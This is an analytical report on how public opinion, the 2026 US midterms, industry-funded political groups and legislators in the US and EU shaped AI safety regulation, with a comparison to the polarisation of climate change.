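A study by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page found that ordinary Americans had almost no independent influence on policy after accounting for the influence of rich people and interest groups. In August 2026, the data journalist G. Elliott Morris discussed a new paper by Peter Enns, who argues that this result came from a mistaken choice of method. If Enns is right, campaigners have less reason to think public support is useless, though it may still not be enough to change policy.

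### Laws that came before the alarm

California and New York regulated the most powerful AI systems before the issue became prominent. Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. In December, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, which imposes similar duties from January 2027. Only 7% of Americans in Navigator's poll that month named AI as one of their five priorities for the government.

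Salience therefore does not explain these two laws well. Individual legislators probably mattered more, particularly Scott Wiener in California and Alex Bores in New York, who sponsored the bills. Broad public support made the bills safer to vote for but left politicians free to decide how strict they should be. Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill by Wiener in 2024, although polls suggested most Californians supported it.

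Illinois has acted on more familiar dangers. In August 2025 it banned companies from offering AI therapy, and since January 2026 it has barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against workers.

Federal politicians spent much of 2026 discussing how to limit such state laws. The White House asked Congress for a national framework that would replace many of them, according to the law firm Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026). In June, a bipartisan pair of House members proposed overriding state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). By late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) identified only one AI measure that Congress might plausibly pass before the elections, a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs.

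The administration offered a voluntary agreement instead. On 29 September, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Many voters want similar measures, but no court can enforce these promises.

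The European Union shows that a government can regulate AI without much public pressure. In a 2017 Eurobarometer survey, 88% of people in the EU agreed that robots and AI require careful management. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the European Parliament approved it in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46. Among other things, the Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. AI still ranked low among public concerns when Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed people in France, Germany and Poland a year later.

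The EU could do this partly because Commission officials draft its laws and no minority can block legislation as easily as 41 senators can in Washington. But a law that few voters follow may be easier to weaken. In July 2026, after corporate lobbying, the EU postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) says the same amendment added bans on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material. EU legislators were evidently willing to delay complicated rules while acting quickly on a harm anyone can understand.

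### What the midterms showed

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 of 435 House seats and 56 of 100 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In the NBC exit poll, 23% of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, report that 76% would oppose a new data centre in their community.

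These figures probably overstate how many votes AI decided, because respondents could call any number of issues major. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* also found that data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters, but not the most important issue. CNN's exit poll asked for one top concern, and 39% chose the economy and 32% democracy, according to The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026). The six answers The Blaze reported add up to 100%, so CNN probably did not offer AI as an option, and its poll can't show where AI would have ranked.

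NBC's question also combined AI with data centres. One respondent could call them a major factor because a planned data centre might raise her electricity bill, and another could give the same answer because he feared human extinction from AI.

In an August survey of 1,000 American adults, 65% opposed data centres in their communities, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, written by the researchers who ran the survey. When asked why, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of electricity and water. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or its makers.

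The researchers found that opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after adjusting for party, ideology and demographics. They suggest that the issue helped Democrats. But Trump had loudly promoted data centres, so some people may have turned against them because they had already turned against him.

Local ballot measures turned concern into law most directly. Voters approved restrictions on data centres in 40 of 41 contests, by the same article's count. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* notes that other trackers give different totals and that some measures were only advisory. It also cites analysts who think developers may build elsewhere. Banning a data centre can protect a town's water supply, but it doesn't make models trained in other towns safer.

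Some politicians changed course before the elections. Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had wanted the state to be the "epicenter of AI development" but announced in 2026 that it would stop issuing permits for new data centres. His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, said the pause existed in name only, and she won. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown defeated Senator Jon Husted after attacking his support for data centre tax breaks.

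These victories don't prove that AI was decisive, because Democrats also won many races where AI was a minor issue. Researchers could learn more by comparing Democrats who campaigned against data centres with Democrats in similar districts who didn't.

### Money on both sides

Two rival groups funded largely by the technology industry tried to influence who would write AI laws. Public First supports stricter rules. Half of the $80 million its campaign arm raised came from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Leading the Future wants light federal regulation, and its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The table's figures are from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published when two of Leading the Future's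 races were still undecided.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Midterm spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 17 | 48 |
| Candidates who won | 10 | 41 |

Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it supported many candidates in safe seats. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that both groups spent heavily in the primaries but mostly stayed out of the general elections.

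The most expensive fight over AI policy was Bores's campaign for a House seat in New York. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him, but he lost the Democratic primary in June. His defeat may also have hurt the winning side. It mobilised AI safety supporters, and Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation after OpenAI employees protested. In November, Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law, won House seats with Public First's help.

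Campaign spending also doesn't always get donors what they want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, Florida's new governor, who then supported state AI regulations that the group's donors oppose. In South Carolina, it spent more than $4 million on the Republican Senate candidate Darline Graham, who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points.

### What Congress has done since

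Since the election, members of both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House. Lau and colleagues report that it has more than two dozen members and plans to help write bills and investigate AI failures. House Democratic committee leaders have asked five AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, but the request is not legally binding.

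The AI-related bill that moved furthest again dealt with a more familiar concern than loss of control. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Members of both parties, motivated more by fear of China than by fear of AI, also tried to amend the annual defence bill to limit chip exports after the scandal over Jensen Huang's relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset.

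Democrats can hold hearings and issue subpoenas from January, but they can't pass most laws alone. Even with every Democratic vote, they need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. To override a veto with everyone voting, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican House members. This favours Leading the Future, which can succeed by blocking a law, over Public First, which has to get one through every stage.

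The FRONTIER Act, a House bill on advanced AI, shows how hard it is to win support from both parties. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote it with Jay Obernolte, a Republican. She is now revising it to override only state laws that are less strict and to require audits when companies use AI to build new AI models. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. The revisions might win over Democrats who want to protect California's law but lose the Republican votes the bill needs in the Senate.

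### Is AI becoming a partisan issue?

On 14 September, two days after Anthropic's chief executive called for slower AI development, Trump dismissed the danger in a series of posts. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) quotes his claim that "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a hoax. He said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and intelligent president, and that limits on the technology would please China.

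Trump also connected the warnings with his political opponents. Hindustan Times' *‘Will be bigger than internet’* reports a post in which he said that the people warning about AI and data centres were "the same people" who had warned about climate change. In another post, quoted in indy100's *Trump calls AI concerns a 'hoax'*, he blamed the "AI Hoax" on the "Radical Left". This was a strange description, since Elon Musk had just endorsed the warnings, and he spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the midterms, much of it to help Republicans.

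House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, offered a milder interpretation, saying Trump meant only that people would not all be dead in ten years, according to Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*. A Republican could accept that interpretation and still vote for safety tests.

Support for strong measures also comes from people who agree on little else. Senator Bernie Sanders, a socialist, has proposed a ban on superintelligence. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, signed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing it until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it.

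Voters are not clearly divided by party on AI either. In a *New York Times*/Siena poll published the day after Trump's posts, slightly more voters trusted Republicans than Democrats to handle AI (Rothschild's *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (2026)). After the election, a poll in Connecticut, New York and New Jersey found that more than 75% of Republicans and 69% of Democrats were concerned about misleading political content made with AI (WSHU's *Poll finds voters concerned about AI-altered political content* (2026)). But fake videos can hurt either party's candidates, so agreement about them may not extend to a pause in AI development.

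### The precedent of climate change

Americans' views on climate change were once much less divided by party. In 2001, about half of Republicans and 60% of Democrats told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2010, the figures were about 30% and 70%, as Aaron McCright and Riley Dunlap found in *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views of Global Warming* (2011).

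Party leaders seem to have contributed to this split. Robert Brulle, Jason Carmichael and Craig Jenkins combined 74 surveys from 2002 to 2010 for *Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change* (2012) and compared changes in concern with possible causes. Extreme weather had no measurable effect. Media coverage affected concern, but it largely followed what politicians were doing and the state of the economy. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula argued in *Party Cues in the News* (2021) that Republicans also became more sceptical in reaction to Democrats talking about the climate.

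If AI follows this pattern, Trump's posts and Democrats' campaigns against AI companies could both make Republicans less worried. The bipartisan support of 2026 would not prevent this. John McCain, the Republican candidate for president in 2008, supported limits on greenhouse gas emissions, but his party turned against them within a few years.

But the comparison is weak. Oil companies shared an interest in casting doubt on climate science, while AI companies fund both sides of the argument about regulation. Limits on emissions can raise the price of petrol for everyone, whereas safety tests would mainly burden a few very large companies. Most Republicans also oppose having a data centre nearby, so many have their own reasons to distrust the industry, whatever Trump says. On the other hand, AI experts agree far less than climate scientists do, so a politician can more easily find a respected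 researcher who thinks the fears about AI are exaggerated.

In October, a month after the posts, most Republicans still told pollsters they wanted more regulation. That is some evidence against a rapid partisan split, but the split over climate change took years to develop.

### What officials think

Surveys of officials can show whether politicians disagree with the public or merely fail to act. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler et al., 2025) surveyed 524 elected local officials in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023, before and after the release of ChatGPT. The share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. It rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, halving the gap between the parties to 16 points.

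Of the officials surveyed, 80% also thought stricter data privacy rules would benefit the country, and 72% said the same of regulation to make sure that AI systems are safe, robust and fair. The parties differed more about policies than about the dangers, so a Republican official might agree with a Democratic colleague that AI threatens jobs, yet vote against her plan for dealing with it.

These results predate Trump's posts by three years and come from county, city and township officials, who don't vote on federal law. The results still suggest that officials can change their minds about AI quickly and that Republicans have no fixed objection to regulating it. In the survey, 52% of officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and Hatz and colleagues recommend training. Without it, officials who want to respond to worried voters may have to rely on a company or a campaign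 group to tell them what a safety law should contain.
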